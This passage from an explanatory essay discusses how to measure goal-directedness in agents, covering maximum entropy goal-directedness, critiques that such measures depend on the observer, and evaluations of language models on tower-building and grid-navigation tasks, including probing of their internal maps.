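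MacDermott and colleagues also acknowledge that MEG measures behaviour only in the conditions an observer has tried. They suggest applying it to situations where an experimenter has intervened, as Kenton and colleagues do. But MEG avoids a weakness of the causal test, which requires someone to label some variables, such as the slipperiness of the ice, as mechanisms. MacDermott and colleagues show that the causal test counts the same mouse as an agent only when those labels are included.

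An observer may need to try many grids to tell the two agents apart. If the goal is at the top right in 99 grids out of 100, the rule-follower reaches it at least 99% of the time. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves a related result about training by reward, which is that a policy that pursues a substitute goal everywhere can still be close to optimal if situations that distinguish the substitute from the intended goal are too rare in training.

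*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* points out that different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. For example, one maze-solver might search systematically while another relies on good rules of thumb. A commenter replied that two such solvers would behave alike only in the mazes somebody had tested.

That is usually right, but a big enough table could remove the difference. There are 2²⁵, or about 34 million, ways to block cells in a five-by-five grid. A table with an entry for every combination of layout, goal position and counter position would have about 21 billion entries, which would fit on a large disk. If every entry held the planner's choice, no experiment on those grids could distinguish the two programs. Anyone who thinks that only the planner has a goal would have to appeal to how it works inside, or to its behaviour in grids the table doesn't cover,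 such as a six-by-six one.

### Can anyone measure it objectively?

Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that neither behaviour nor internal workings will provide an objective measure of goal-directedness. In one of their examples, the grid contains no cheese, so every policy is equally good at getting cheese, and a mouse looking for it is indistinguishable from one that wanders at random. In another, a black hole will swallow the mouse whichever way it turns, so every policy is equally good at reaching the black hole. Whether the mouse counts as seeking the black hole then depends on how the observer sets up the model.

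MEG is zero in the first case, because nothing the mouse does affects whether it gets cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is the highest score any behaviour could get there, so it doesn't show that the mouse lacks the goal. They are right, and the knight looking for the Grail would score zero for the same reason. But MacDermott and colleagues present MEG as a measure of evidence for goal-directedness, and say that a lack of evidence does not necessarily mean a lack of goal-directedness.

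A deeper difficulty is that several goals fit the same behaviour, as with the crying baby. A mouse might be after this piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and an observer can always specify the goal more narrowly. The problem gets harder if two mice compete for the same cheese, because each mouse's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, and the calculation soon becomes too large to carry out.

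Identifying a system's goal by looking inside it is also difficult. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and trained classifiers to identify which task a network had learned from its internal numbers. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goals are not directly encoded, because many different sets of numbers can produce the same behaviour.

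This is weak evidence for such a general conclusion. Two kinds of classifier failed on raw numbers, but a better method might succeed. Sorting data points is also not much like pursuing a goal.

The best reply to the whole argument is that a measure can depend on a choice of model and still be objective once someone has made that choice. A train's speed depends on whether we measure it from the platform or from another train, but not on anyone's opinion. Similarly, an observer has to decide which grids to try and what counts as success. After that, it is a fact that the planner with a current map gets past the block from all 24 starts and the rule-follower from five.

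*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects to a similar view because it makes agency a property of perspective and not of the system. The comparison with speed answers part of this objection, since a relation can be real. But physicists have exact rules for converting speeds between viewpoints, and nobody has such rules for goals. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves accept that the measures can be useful if people state the assumptions behind them. Their argument is therefore stronger against the idea of a single correct score than against comparing two systems under stated conditions.

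### Ability and effort

A planner with an outdated map pursues its goal and fails, so a measure of success alone would underrate it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by asking how much of its ability a system uses:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

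If a system would score 10 points by choosing randomly and 20 by using its abilities fully, and it actually scores 16, its goal-directedness is 0.6.

In March and April 2025, eight language models, most of them released in 2024 or earlier, were asked to build towers from blocks whose heights they could measure only roughly. The models measured a block repeatedly when their only task was to estimate its height. When the estimate was one step in building a tower, every model took fewer measurements, and most built worse towers than they could have. One model wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but it measured each only once before going ahead. On another task, no model performed perfectly, but two came close to using their full abilities.

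The method assumes that performance on a small task reveals what a model can do. It also covers only the goal in the instructions. A model trained to finish quickly might measure less because it was also pursuing that goal.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a language model on grids much like the one above, from 7 to 15 cells across. Reflecting or rotating the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, did not significantly change the model's performance. The rule-follower would fail many of these tests. The model was less reliable when the grid contained a key that opened nothing. It picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves took it towards the key.

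They also trained a classifier to reconstruct the grid, as the model represented it, from the model's internal activity. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were right in the reconstructed one. Evidence like this could distinguish a planner with an outdated map from the rule-follower, even though the two make the same moves.

The figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often an inaccurate map would make a mistaken move look correct by chance. In an open grid, two of the four moves are often equally good, so chance agreement could be common. Arghal and colleagues also altered the model's internal activity directly, but changing a single layer at the points where they had read off the map had no effect on its moves. So they have shown that the map can be read there, but not that the model uses it to choose a route.
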